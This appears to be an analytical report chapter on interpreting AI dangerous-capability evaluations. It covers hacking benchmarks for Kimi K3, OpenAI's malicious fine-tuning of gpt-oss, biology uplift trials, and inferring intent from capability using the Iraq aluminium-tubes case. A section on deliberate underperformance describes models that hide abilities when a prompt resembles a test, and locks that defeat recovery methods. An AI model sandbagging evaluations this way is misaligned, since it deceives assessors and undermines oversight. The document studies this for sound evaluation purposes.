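| Network attacks completed | – | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

Code execution means running any program the attacker chooses, which lets the attacker take over the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench without ever achieving code execution, because the benchmark gives credit for earlier stages, such as crashing the browser. The percentages alone don't show the most important difference between Kimi K3 and the strongest models.

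### "It can"

A single genuine success refutes the claim that a model cannot do something under any conditions. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once, so that claim is false for Kimi K3. Whether one success in ten counts as an ability depends on how reliable the success has to be. McFadyen and colleagues required at least two successes, so it would not count under their rule. A company that wanted a tool for testing its own defences would probably agree with them, but a criminal might accept one success in ten, because a single break-in can be profitable enough to make up for nine failures.

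Ten attempts also give only a rough idea of the true success rate. Statisticians express this with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would include the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests. For one success in ten, the interval runs from about 0.3% to 45%. The upper limit is the rate *p* at which a model would succeed once or never in only 2.5% of ten-attempt tests:

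(1 − *p*)^10 + 10 · *p* · (1 − *p*)^9 = 0.025,

which gives a *p* of about 0.445. The lower limit is the rate at which even one success in ten would be equally unlikely.

If the true rate is 10%, someone who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of succeeding at least once. That chance would be under 3% at the low end of the interval and over 99% at the high end. The test shows that the attack is possible for Kimi K3, but it does not show whether a persistent attacker would nearly always succeed or nearly always fail.

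Real attempts are not independent either. If Kimi K3 made the same mistake about the network nine times, it may well make it again. Failed attempts on a real network can also alert its defenders. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the 65% applies at most to an attacker whom nobody notices.

The comparison with stronger models is also uncertain, because a gap at least this large would appear in about 6% of comparisons even if Kimi K3 and the model that succeeded six times had the same true success rate. The average number of steps is probably better evidence that Kimi K3 is weaker, because it also counts how far the failed runs got. But that average is somewhat misleading by itself. If it covers the same ten attempts, the one complete attack raised it to 17, and the other nine averaged about 15 steps.

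UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can autonomously attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone tells it to and it already has access to the network. This wording rightly limits the kind of target and makes clear that the model had an instruction and a way in. But "systems" is plural, and the model completed an attack on only one artificial network, whose builders had deliberately left a path through it. The sentence also omits the success rate of one in ten, which the assessment gives just before it. A newspaper that quoted the conclusion alone would make Kimi K3 appear much more reliable than it was in the test.

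### "It cannot"

The 41 failures on ExploitBench look more conclusive than one success in ten. If a model's true success rate is *p*, its chance of failing all 41 tasks is (1 − *p*)^41. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 7%, so 7% is the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval.

A 7% success rate could still be useful to an attacker. An attacker who tried ten suitable flaws, with an independent 7% chance of success on each, would succeed at least once about half the time. An assessor would need about 300 failures in a row to bring the upper limit down to 1%.

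The 41 tasks all involve flaws in one part of one browser, so they are not the random sample of flaws that matter that the calculation also assumes. One missing skill could account for every failure, in which case the 41 results are closer to one piece of evidence than to 41. If a user or a later tool supplied that skill, many of the failures could become successes together. Kimi K3 might also do much better on other software, such as the software in a cheap printer.

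Even a perfect sample would only show how often the model succeeds in the set-up the assessors used. They still have to account for other reasons for failure. UK AISI and CAISI addressed refusals, which are an unlikely explanation for the zeros because Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. However, they ran only a selective set of tests because of how the model was hosted, and they describe no further training.

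Scores can also shift for reasons that nobody reports. Earlier in July, CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% in the joint assessment. The difference is about a third of the gap between GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and the joint assessment does not explain it. The most likely cause is a change in set-up or scoring.

A wide margin of failure can partly make up for methods the assessors did not try. If a model fails tasks far easier than the feared one, despite a determined effort to make it succeed, a better prompt is unlikely to get it to perform the feared task. If it fails only narrowly, the next version of some agent software might be enough for it to succeed.

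### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The most demanding test for a model with public weights is to modify it as an attacker would. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* how OpenAI did this to its own gpt-oss model before publishing the weights. They call the method malicious fine-tuning, where fine-tuning means further training on a chosen set of tasks.

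OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and millions of dollars to spend on computing, who could train gpt-oss further but could not build such a model from scratch. They took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's best methods of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. They first cut the model's refusal rate to almost zero, with no loss of general ability. They then trained one version for biology, with access to a web browser, and another for hacking.

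The biology training made a large difference on some tests. On a set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the modified version scored above the human expert baseline. The modified version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, although OpenAI had built practice data specifically to address that weakness.

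The main comparison was between the modified gpt-oss and o3, which OpenAI already sold and had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. On four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 on average, and 3–5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1.

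The hacking training achieved very little. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and all the models failed every simulated network unless the researchers gave them hints. Wallace and colleagues attributed most failures to general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands and abandoning promising approaches. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of professional-level hacking exercises. Someone searching published code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live system could not.

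OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these tests and concluded that the modified model had not reached "High" in either field. OpenAI then published the weights.

The hacking result is good evidence, for its time, that the model lacked the ability. Four of the five simulated networks were easy, and the model failed them even after a serious attempt to improve it. The biology result is less secure because the margins were small and varied between tests. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their agent software simple. They also did not put back the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

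The study should be read with caution because OpenAI was judging its own model and wanted to release it. But OpenAI gave malicious training only to gpt-oss and compared it with unmodified rivals, so the study probably exaggerates how far gpt-oss exceeded what was already public, which weakens the case for release.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls worst-case testing with hostile fine-tuning a necessary step before an open release. It also recommends that developers consider what happens when users compress a model, merge it with another or use its outputs to train a new one. By that standard, the zero for Kimi K3 is weak evidence about the copies that other people might make from its weights.

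Any finding that a model cannot do something also goes out of date. The gpt-oss weights have been public since 2025, and anyone can combine them with software that did not exist when OpenAI ran its tests. Kimi K3, a newer model, completed its simulated network about a year after gpt-oss failed on all the networks it was given. The networks were different, so the two results do not measure progress, but nobody should have treated the 2025 finding as true of open-weight models in general.

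### Deliberate underperformance

A model can also fail a test because something in its training or instructions lowers its score under test conditions, which researchers call sandbagging. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sandbagging from ordinary failure and from refusing for safety reasons. In some cases the developer causes it, for example by training a model to answer correctly only when the prompt contains a password. In others it emerges from what the model has learned, and the paper cites controlled experiments in which models underperformed without being explicitly told to.

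In the first case, any plan to deceive the assessor comes from the developer. In the second, the model itself tends to behave differently when the prompt resembles a test. In both cases the score understates what the model can do, and an assessor who sees only the answers may not be able to tell.

To study the problem, researchers build models that hide abilities on purpose, then try to recover those abilities. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) did this with eleven password-locked models. They adjusted a few of each model's internal signals to match their values when it answered honestly. This recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores, about as much as further training does. Niyigaba and colleagues switched off a small share of the internal components in four open-weight models instructed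 to do badly. This recovered part of the lost performance and lowered accuracy under honest instructions by at most 1.25 percentage points.

These results are encouraging, but the researchers had two advantages over a real assessor. They knew that the models were hiding something, and they could compare each model with its own honest behaviour. Le and colleagues partly got round this by showing that an adjustment worked out on school science questions also recovered hazardous knowledge that a model was hiding, so an assessor could start with harmless questions. But an adjustment that worked for one way of hiding an ability did not work for another, and another kind of lock, which disrupts the model's processing afresh at every step, made the method fail completely. If an assessor tries such methods and recovers nothing, the model may have nothing to hide or may have a lock that the methods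 cannot open.

Test scores can sometimes reveal that a model is underperforming. One of the models that Le and colleagues trained got 85% of multiple-choice questions right in ordinary use and 4% when the prompt indicated a test. Guessing among four options would get about 25%, so a model that scores 4% must be identifying the right answers and avoiding them. Underperformance would be much harder to detect in a model that scored exactly 25%.

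Both recovery methods need access to the model's internal workings, which only the developer of a closed model can give. Nothing in the Kimi K3 results suggests sandbagging, although the institutes do not describe a test for it.

### "It would matter"

A model may have a dangerous capability without increasing anyone's ability to cause harm. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with their own skills, money and tools, so it depends on who the user is.

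In July 2026, a criminal who expected the American companies to ban him could turn only to other open-weight models as alternatives to Kimi K3. GLM-5.2 got only to step 11 of the simulated attack, so Kimi K3 gave him a new capability. An intelligence service with its own hackers already had people who could complete the attack in about 20 hours, but the model might save it time or let it run more attacks at once. CSIS also recommends that assessors ask whether the same capability helps defenders, as it often does in hacking.

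A test result depends heavily on who is using the AI. According to CSIS, researchers in 2026 used AI models trained on genomes to design viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. The work required expert researchers, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory screening, so it is better evidence of what AI adds to a well-equipped laboratory than of what it adds to an amateur.

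Developers like marginal risk as a standard because it excludes dangers that existed before the new model. But small increases in risk accumulate. If each of ten releases raised an attacker's chance of success by a tenth, every developer could truthfully call its contribution small, yet the ten releases together would multiply the chance by about 2.6. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and say that developers should also consider absolute risk, meaning the total danger once the model is available.

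### Uplift trials in biology

The most direct way to measure a model's effect is to give it to some people and not others. A randomised trial selects who gets it at random, so any large difference in results is probably due to the model. People often call these trials "uplift studies". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids using that as its main term because the term doesn't specify the study's design or the quantity it measures, and the three studies below differ in both.

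Early results were reassuring. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that in an OpenAI study with 100 participants, GPT-4 produced at most a mild and statistically insignificant improvement in planning biological threats. An exercise by the research organisation RAND found no significant difference in the viability of attack plans. Both tested much weaker models than today's and concerned plans on paper.

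Three larger or longer studies appeared in 2026. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the trial that CSIS cited, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues had novices work in a real laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues had novices solve problems on a computer. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues had novices write attack plans, which experts scored.

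| Study | Participants | Task | Effect of AI access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices: 77 with AI and the internet, 76 with the internet only | Eight weeks of practical laboratory work | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices, with AI or with the internet only | Eight sets of biology problems, some taking up to 13 hours | 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
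| Gupta and colleagues, biology part | 139 novices: 49 with AI, 45 without, 45 first without and then with | Writing or revising an attack plan | No improvement large enough to meet the study's threshold |

The laboratory trial has the best design. An independent statistician assigned the participants at random, and the staff who judged their samples did not know who had used AI. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Together they model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts but no instruction beyond safety training and a short course on using AI. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with their safety filters off.

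Only four people with AI and five without finished all three core tasks. This result is too weak to show that AI does not help, because so few people finished that the trial could not have ruled out a considerable effect. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have detected it only about 36% of the time.

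Results from the parts of the work that more people completed suggest a modest benefit. Of the participants with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks, and their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing the results, so it carries less weight than the main comparison.

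Experts had expected a much larger effect. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Hong and colleagues report the forecasts as 27% finishing the core tasks with AI and 12% without. Both were too high, which is a good reason to run trials instead of relying on expert judgement.

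### Why the laboratory result may not last

One explanation for the poor results is that laboratory work requires manual skill, which nobody can learn from text. Consistent with this, participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another cause when they re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models.

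In the DNA task, participants first had to choose the right pieces from a collection, which takes computation and no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group who asked for the right pieces, but many of them had asked for several and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 completed the task. The success rate for the practical part was therefore as high as 41%, about twice what the original count implied.

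Much of the trouble came from the models' advice. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, as saying that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect that future trials could find a larger effect. This prediction is reasonable but needs a new trial to confirm it, because some people who used the wrong pieces might have failed at the practical work anyway, and those who chose correctly may have been more careful.

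Experts also disagree about how much protection inexperience provides. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that biosecurity professionals rely on this protection too much, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this view some support, since more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, which experts had thought hard to learn without a teacher. But nearly everyone failed to complete the full sequence, even with a laboratory and supplies that a real attacker would have to obtain.

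### Comparing the three studies

The computer-based study found a far larger effect than the laboratory trial, although both used models of about the same generation. The difference is therefore probably due to the tasks, and the factor of 4.16 applies only to answering biology questions.

That study also has a weaker design. The ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI, and most of the other 47 did a single task each. It found that the models often scored higher alone than the novices did when using them. Novices did not know how to get the models' best answers, or could not recognise a good answer when they had one. Both the computer study and the laboratory trial may therefore underestimate what a practised user could achieve.

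Gupta and colleagues studied 527 people across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios, using a model that had not yet been released. Experts scored the plans without knowing which involved AI. An improvement counted as "material" only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least 10% of the scoring range, and appeared both when people wrote a new plan with AI and when they used AI to revise an old one. Only the radiological scenario met this standard. The developer then changed the model's training and its content filters, and the new version no longer exceeded the thresholds.

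Fixing the thresholds in advance prevented the researchers from choosing a definition of danger that suited the results. But a model can fall short of such a demanding standard and still help. In the chemical scenario, AI improved the non-scientific side of plans that people were revising, although not enough to meet the study's threshold for material uplift. The finding for biology should therefore be "no material uplift as defined", which is narrower than "no uplift". Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores are experts' predictions.

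Comparing people who use AI with people who don't may also become less useful as AI becomes part of ordinary work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, to help them make a piece of AI training software run faster. With Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. This design measures how much a new model adds over an old one, which is often what someone deciding on a release needs to know. METR has tried it only on this software task, so the pilot provides no evidence about biology.

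GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate effects outside the laboratory. Real attackers have a harder task than the participants because they must obtain materials and avoid the police, but they may have years to practise and colleagues to help them. GovAI recommends starting to design trials for experts as well as novices, and running trials every six months because models are released much faster than careful studies can be completed.

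### How to word a finding

Assessors should report how confident they are in a finding and what they did not test, along with the version, the conditions and the score. The confidence interval covers only the chance variation in a limited number of attempts. Whether a simulated network resembles a real one is a matter of judgement, so assessors should state their confidence in the resemblance separately, in words.

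A positive finding about Kimi K3 might read:

Kimi K3, as released on 16 July 2026, completed the simulated network attack The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts (95% interval: 0.3% to 45%). Each attempt began with access to the network and could use up to 100 million tokens. The network had no active defenders, and we did not test the model on one that did. We have high confidence that the model can complete this exercise and low confidence about how often it would succeed against a real company.

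For the failures, the assessor should replace "cannot" with "did not" and describe the search:

> The same version did not achieve code execution on any of 41 flaws in one browser component. Refusals do not explain this result. We did not train the model further or check for deliberate underperformance. We have moderate confidence that the result holds for the unmodified model with current tools, but no confidence that it holds for modified copies. We will review this result in six months or when better tools appear.

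The confidence levels and review date are examples for the assessors to replace with their own. The last two sentences are the most likely to be cut when somebody summarises the report, so it helps to put a short version of them in the headline finding: "did not, when unmodified, in July 2026".

A claim about real-world effect needs a comparison between people, which the Kimi K3 assessment did not make. The honest wording there is "We have not measured whether access to this model makes attackers more successful." Where a trial exists, the finding should name the participants and the task, and give the size of effect that the trial could have missed:

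In a 2025 trial with 153 novices, access to AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a set of laboratory tasks. The trial would probably have missed a doubling of the odds of success. It did not test experts or later models.

Hong and colleagues also warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. Gupta and colleagues state beside their main chart that meeting a threshold does not mean that a plan would have worked or that the model is available without safeguards.

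None of these wordings mentions what anyone plans to do. The phrase "when directed to do so" in the Kimi K3 assessment is useful because it attributes the decision to attack to the person who gives the instruction. "Kimi K3 seeks to break into companies" would turn a test result into a claim about motive, and "China has built a hacking weapon" would add claims about the model's purpose and the state's plans. If a minister asks the assessors what Moonshot AI intends to do with the model, they should answer that they did not test that.

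## What capability evidence says about intent

A minister who learns that nobody tested Moonshot AI's intentions might still ask whether they can be inferred, even weakly, from Kimi K3's hacking scores. People who argue about dual-use systems tend to give one of two answers.

On one view, technical findings about an AI system provide no evidence of intent. A screwdriver's owner can change his plans for it without changing the tool, so examining the tool can't reveal his plans.

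On the other view, a system's design reveals what its makers intend, because engineering costs money and few people pay for features they don't want. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3–5%, while bombs typically use about 90%. Inspectors who find a state enriching to 90% therefore have evidence about its plans, even if its officials say nothing. They still have to check for other explanations, since some submarines and research reactors also use highly enriched uranium.

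Both views are right about the examples their supporters choose. We can't infer an owner's purpose from a tool's ability to open a paint can, because almost any stiff, flat tool can do it. Uranium enriched to 90% is evidence of purpose, because enrichment to that level doesn't happen by accident. The cases differ in how likely the feature would be if the owner had some other purpose.

### Likelihood ratios

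Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a piece of evidence is under two rival explanations:

likelihood ratio = *p*(feature | purpose A) / *p*(feature | purpose B).

The vertical bar means "if this is the purpose". To update an opinion, one multiplies the odds held beforehand by the ratio:

new odds of A against B = old odds × likelihood ratio.

If the likelihood ratio is 1, the feature is equally likely under a sinister purpose and an innocent one, and the odds don't change. A ratio of 10 turns even odds into 10 to 1. A feature that is certain under the sinister purpose is still worthless as evidence if it is just as certain under the innocent one. People who reason from "it could be used for that" usually consider only how likely the feature is under the sinister purpose.

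Design features are the most direct evidence of what a system was meant for. They are evidence of what its users intend only to the extent that the users are the people who designed it and haven't changed their minds.

### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In March 2001 US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of a strong aluminium alloy called 7075-T6, and they obtained samples from a shipment seized on its way there. The Washington Post (2003) described the tubes as 81 millimetres across and about a metre long. *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* (Albright, 2003) reports that Iraq wanted more than 100,000 of them.

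The Central Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency concluded that Iraq was buying the tubes to use as rotors, the fast-spinning cylinders inside the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which employs the government's main nuclear experts, thought they were bodies for a small artillery rocket, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed. In October 2002 a joint estimate gave the majority's view that the tubes were "compelling evidence" of a revived nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion of March 2003, American investigators found no such programme and judged that rockets best explained the purchase. The fullest account of the mistake is *Case Study* (2005), the Iraq chapter of the report by the Robb-Silberman commission, which President George W. Bush appointed.

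Some evidence supported the centrifuge reading. The alloy was strong, and Iraq demanded tighter manufacturing tolerances than a cheap rocket seemed to need. The dimensions resembled those of some old centrifuge designs, one of which Iraq had worked on before the 1991 Gulf War. The army's own specialists in conventional weapons called the tubes a poor choice for rockets. Iraq had also hidden a large nuclear programme before 1991, and the agencies had badly underestimated it.

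But the tubes had exactly the same dimensions, including wall thickness, as those in the Nasser 81, a rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. They were also made of the same alloy, which at least 14 other countries had used in rockets. The army's specialists did not know the Nasser 81's dimensions, although the Department of Energy had circulated them within the government in August 2001. In its July 2004 report, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence called the specialists' work a "serious lapse", and the Robb-Silberman commission agreed.

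The tubes were too narrow for centrifuges, and their walls were too thick. A government laboratory found that they could enrich uranium, but only badly. Iraq's prototype centrifuge from before the Gulf War had four to five times the capacity. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of these poor centrifuges to make material for one bomb a year, but it was ordering enough tubes for at least 100,000, more than any country trying to build a bomb had ever run. An army can easily use up that many rocket tubes.

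### Why "could be used" was not "was meant for"

All the agencies agreed that the tubes could be used in centrifuges. The CIA reported this consensus to senior policymakers alongside its own conclusion about what the tubes were for. The commission found that by concentrating on whether the tubes could work in centrifuges, analysts had in effect set aside the evidence that the tubes were better suited to rockets.

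Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that an analyst starts with even odds that Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges or for rockets. Tubes bought for centrifuges would certainly be usable in them, but strong tubes of this kind bought for rockets might also be usable in centrifuges half the time. The likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.5, or 2, so learning that the tubes could work in centrifuges raises the odds that Iraq wanted them for that purpose only to 2 to 1.

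The next piece of evidence is the match with the Nasser 81. Someone ordering rocket tubes would very probably order that size, say with a probability of 0.9, while someone ordering rotors might arrive at it by chance with a probability of 0.03, a ratio of 30 in favour of rockets. The combined odds are 2 to 30, which puts the probability of centrifuges at about 6%. An analyst who had started at 4 to 1 for centrifuges would end at about 21%.

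The analyst should count the match in diameter, length, wall thickness and alloy only once, because anyone who copies an existing rocket gets all four together. Multiplying a separate likelihood ratio for each would greatly exaggerate the case.

CIA analysts explained the match by saying that rockets were Iraq's cover story. A state hiding a centrifuge programme might well order tubes in a rocket's dimensions. If the chance of that was 0.3 instead of 0.03, the match would favour rockets by only 3 to 1, and the probability of centrifuges would rise back to 40%. The cover story therefore deserved investigation, but even a plausible one could only weaken the evidence for rockets. The match would be evidence for centrifuges only if bomb-makers were more likely than rocket-makers to order rocket-sized tubes.

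Some analysts treated Iraq's statement that the tubes were for rockets as a sign of deception, and so as support for the nuclear theory. If Iraq would have said "rockets" whether or not it was true, the statement had a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should not have changed anyone's mind. Iraq's possible answers also could not all count against it. If an admission would have made centrifuges more likely, its absence must make them less likely, if only slightly.

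The CIA also commissioned tests in which contractors spun the tubes. The first test reached 60,000 revolutions per minute. A second round, in January 2003, seemed to show that the tubes were too weak, until the contractors issued a correction that the CIA read as a success at 90,000. The Department of Energy was not persuaded. A clear failure would have been useful, because a tube that flies apart can't be used as a rotor without modification, but a success could add very little, since everyone already accepted that the tubes might work.

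The Nasser 81 was probably a copy of an Italian rocket, the Medusa, and getting the Medusa's exact specifications would have been easier and more informative. A CIA officer suggested doing so, but the agency refused in early September 2002, saying it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges.

The rocket explanation did not fully account for the evidence. Investigators found that Iraq had accepted lower-quality tubes for the same rockets while still trying to buy precise ones abroad. They attributed this largely to frightened engineers who tightened the specifications to appear to be solving the rocket's accuracy problems. That seems a little convenient, but the theory that the tubes were meant for rotors did not explain the precision well either. The tubes would have needed substantial reworking to become rotors, so there was little reason to pay for a precise finish that machining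 would remove.

The Department of Energy was right about the tubes but wrongly thought that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme. It relied on other purchases and a report about uranium from Niger that turned out to be based on forged documents.

### Evidence of purpose in AI systems

A general-purpose AI model is a harder case than the tubes, because its developer does not have to choose each of its abilities separately. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4, which could navigate a map and draw pictures in LaTeX, a typesetting language, without specific training in either. A model trained to write and repair software will learn much about how software breaks. If the chance that it can hack is 0.95 when the developer wanted a weapon and 0.9 when the developer wanted a programming assistant, the ratio is about 1.06. Those figures are invented too, but any realistic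 ones would give a ratio near 1. Kimi K3's completed network attack is therefore almost no evidence of what Moonshot AI built the model for.

Project Ploughshares' *The dilemma of dual-use AI* says that civilian developers know their products may have dual uses but do not design with those uses in mind. Someone who foresees a use and goes ahead anyway has some responsibility for it, but foreseeing a use is different from intending it.

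Narrow systems reveal more about intent than general-purpose ones. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes a Chinese dataset for training models to find the radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers. The dataset is called Zhousidun, the Chinese name for the Aegis naval combat system. Such a model needs very little computing power compared with a chatbot, so a rule based on the number of training operations would miss it, even though its purpose is much easier to infer.

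Suppose an assessor is examining an image-recognition system whose owner says it monitors port traffic. The rival explanation is that the owner built it to target warships. The probabilities in the table are illustrative, and an assessor would need to justify each one.

| Finding | Probability if made for targeting | Probability if made for port traffic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| It recognises ships | 0.99 | 0.95 | about 1 |
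| A navy is among the customers | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 |
| The developer tested it on particular classes of destroyer | 0.5 | 0.02 | 25 |
| The training labels mark radars and missile launchers | 0.6 | 0.01 | 60 |
| It sends coordinates in a format that a missile's guidance system reads | 0.3 | 0.001 | 300 |

The capability itself has the lowest ratio. The findings with high ratios concern choices that took effort and would have been pointless if the system were meant for watching ferries. As with the tubes, the ratios for the labels and the tests should not simply be multiplied, because a developer who does one will probably do the other.

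The table also shows why the absence of a missile interface is only weak evidence against targeting. If the assessor looks for the interface and doesn't find it, the likelihood ratio is 0.7 / 0.999, or about 0.7, so the odds of targeting fall by less than a third. The drop is small because most systems at an early stage of a targeting project would not have the interface yet.

Hickey observes that fine-tuning data reveals more about the people behind a model than pre-training data, which is huge and general. A company that pre-trains on much of the internet will collect naval manuals along with unrelated text. If it then spends a month fine-tuning on labelled examples of destroyers, that is a deliberate choice. The choice could still have an innocent, or at least defensive, explanation, such as a navy wanting to know how easily a machine can spot its own ships.

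Tests are ambiguous in the same way. Anthropic measures how well models help locate people and guide drones, and OpenAI trained a version of gpt-oss to be as good as possible at biological threats. Both companies gave safety as the reason. The tests alone can't confirm that, but what the developer does with the results can help. A company that adds safeguards after finding a dangerous skill is acting differently from one that keeps training until the score goes up and then sends it to a defence ministry.

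Quantities and customers can be evidence of intent, much as under the "types and quantities" test for chemicals. One licence sold to a naval college suggests use in teaching, while ten thousand copies made to run on a drone's onboard computer suggest use in drones. A military customer is weaker evidence than it sounds, since armies also buy software for payroll and translation. The sale is also better evidence of the buyer's plans than of the developer's purpose.

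### When a developer removes a capability

Removing a capability can be evidence of purpose, just as building one in can. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology texts from the training data of gpt-oss. A developer that wanted to sell a biological weapons assistant would be unlikely to do that, so the filtering is evidence against that purpose.

Removing a skill from a model is only limited evidence of the developer's intent. The developer may cut the skill from the public model and keep it in an internal one, as a developer that wanted the skill for itself would do. It may also have removed the skill out of worry about lawsuits or bad press, in which case the removal will last only while that worry does. And if the weights are public, someone else may restore the skill.

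Removing a dual-use capability is stronger evidence of benign intent when the developer loses revenue by doing it. Any developer could delete a few thousand documents that no customer would miss, just for show. A company planning to exploit a model's knowledge of viruses would be less willing to give up paying customers in legitimate biology to keep the model ignorant of them. Failure to remove a capability, however, is weak evidence that a developer wants it for harm. Most developers leave most of their models' dual-use abilities alone because removing them is difficult and may damage useful ones.

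### Vaynman and Volpe on distinguishability

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe use the term "distinguishability" for how well one state can tell another's military technology from its civilian technology. In their general theory, it depends on what the technology looks like, whether developers build the civilian and military versions the same way, where and how owners deploy it, and how quickly someone could convert one version into the other. A technology has low distinguishability when everything an outsider can observe has a likelihood ratio near 1.

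The second variable, integration, is how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology. It determines how much an inspection reveals. An inspector in a uranium plant learns little about the host country's tanks, while an inspector with access to a country's satellites might learn how its whole army communicates.

| | Used for few things | Used for many things |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles and space rockets from the 1970s: treaties limited the missiles | Warships in the 1920s and 1930s: treaties limited them, and states checked from outside |
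| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear material: states accepted intrusive inspections | Satellites since the 1970s, cyber weapons and drones: almost no agreements |

In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the "dead zone" for arms control, where checking requires close access that states can't safely grant. They call AI's civilian and military applications "virtually indistinguishable". Software that routes parcels can also route drones, and a military that takes over a civilian system might convert it in hours instead of months. AI also removes some visible signs of military use. For example, a self-steering cargo ship with hidden missiles doesn't need the crew quarters that would reveal it as a warship.

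Sceptics of arms control earlier reached a similar conclusion, that a general-purpose technology from the civilian world will be exceptionally hard to control. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports their argument and accepts that a total ban on military AI is probably infeasible.

### Objections to the claim that military and civilian AI can't be separated

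The most useful objection is that "AI" is too large a unit. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI when the paper came out, applies Vaynman and Volpe's idea of distinguishability to each stage of a model's life. He rates algorithms very low, training data low, computing power slightly higher, software built around a model in the middle, and specialised military hardware high. The same weights can run in a call centre or a launcher, so an inspector can't determine a model's use from its weights alone.

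Hickey also explains why other states could infer intent more easily from narrow systems. A missile defence that can stop only short- and medium-range missiles shows which threats it is meant to counter, because it would be of little use against anything else. A general model that can predict the path of any missile does not limit its owner to particular threats. But even a narrow system is clear evidence of intent only if other states trust its launcher, as the dispute over Aegis Ashore showed.

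Gupta and Reddie raise a second objection, using counterexamples. Ukraine's army runs small models, about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models, on modest computers aboard its drones. An inspector who could open one of these drones would have little doubt about its purpose. Vaynman and Volpe's claim is therefore strong for general-purpose models in a data centre but much weaker for finished weapons and the specialised models inside them.

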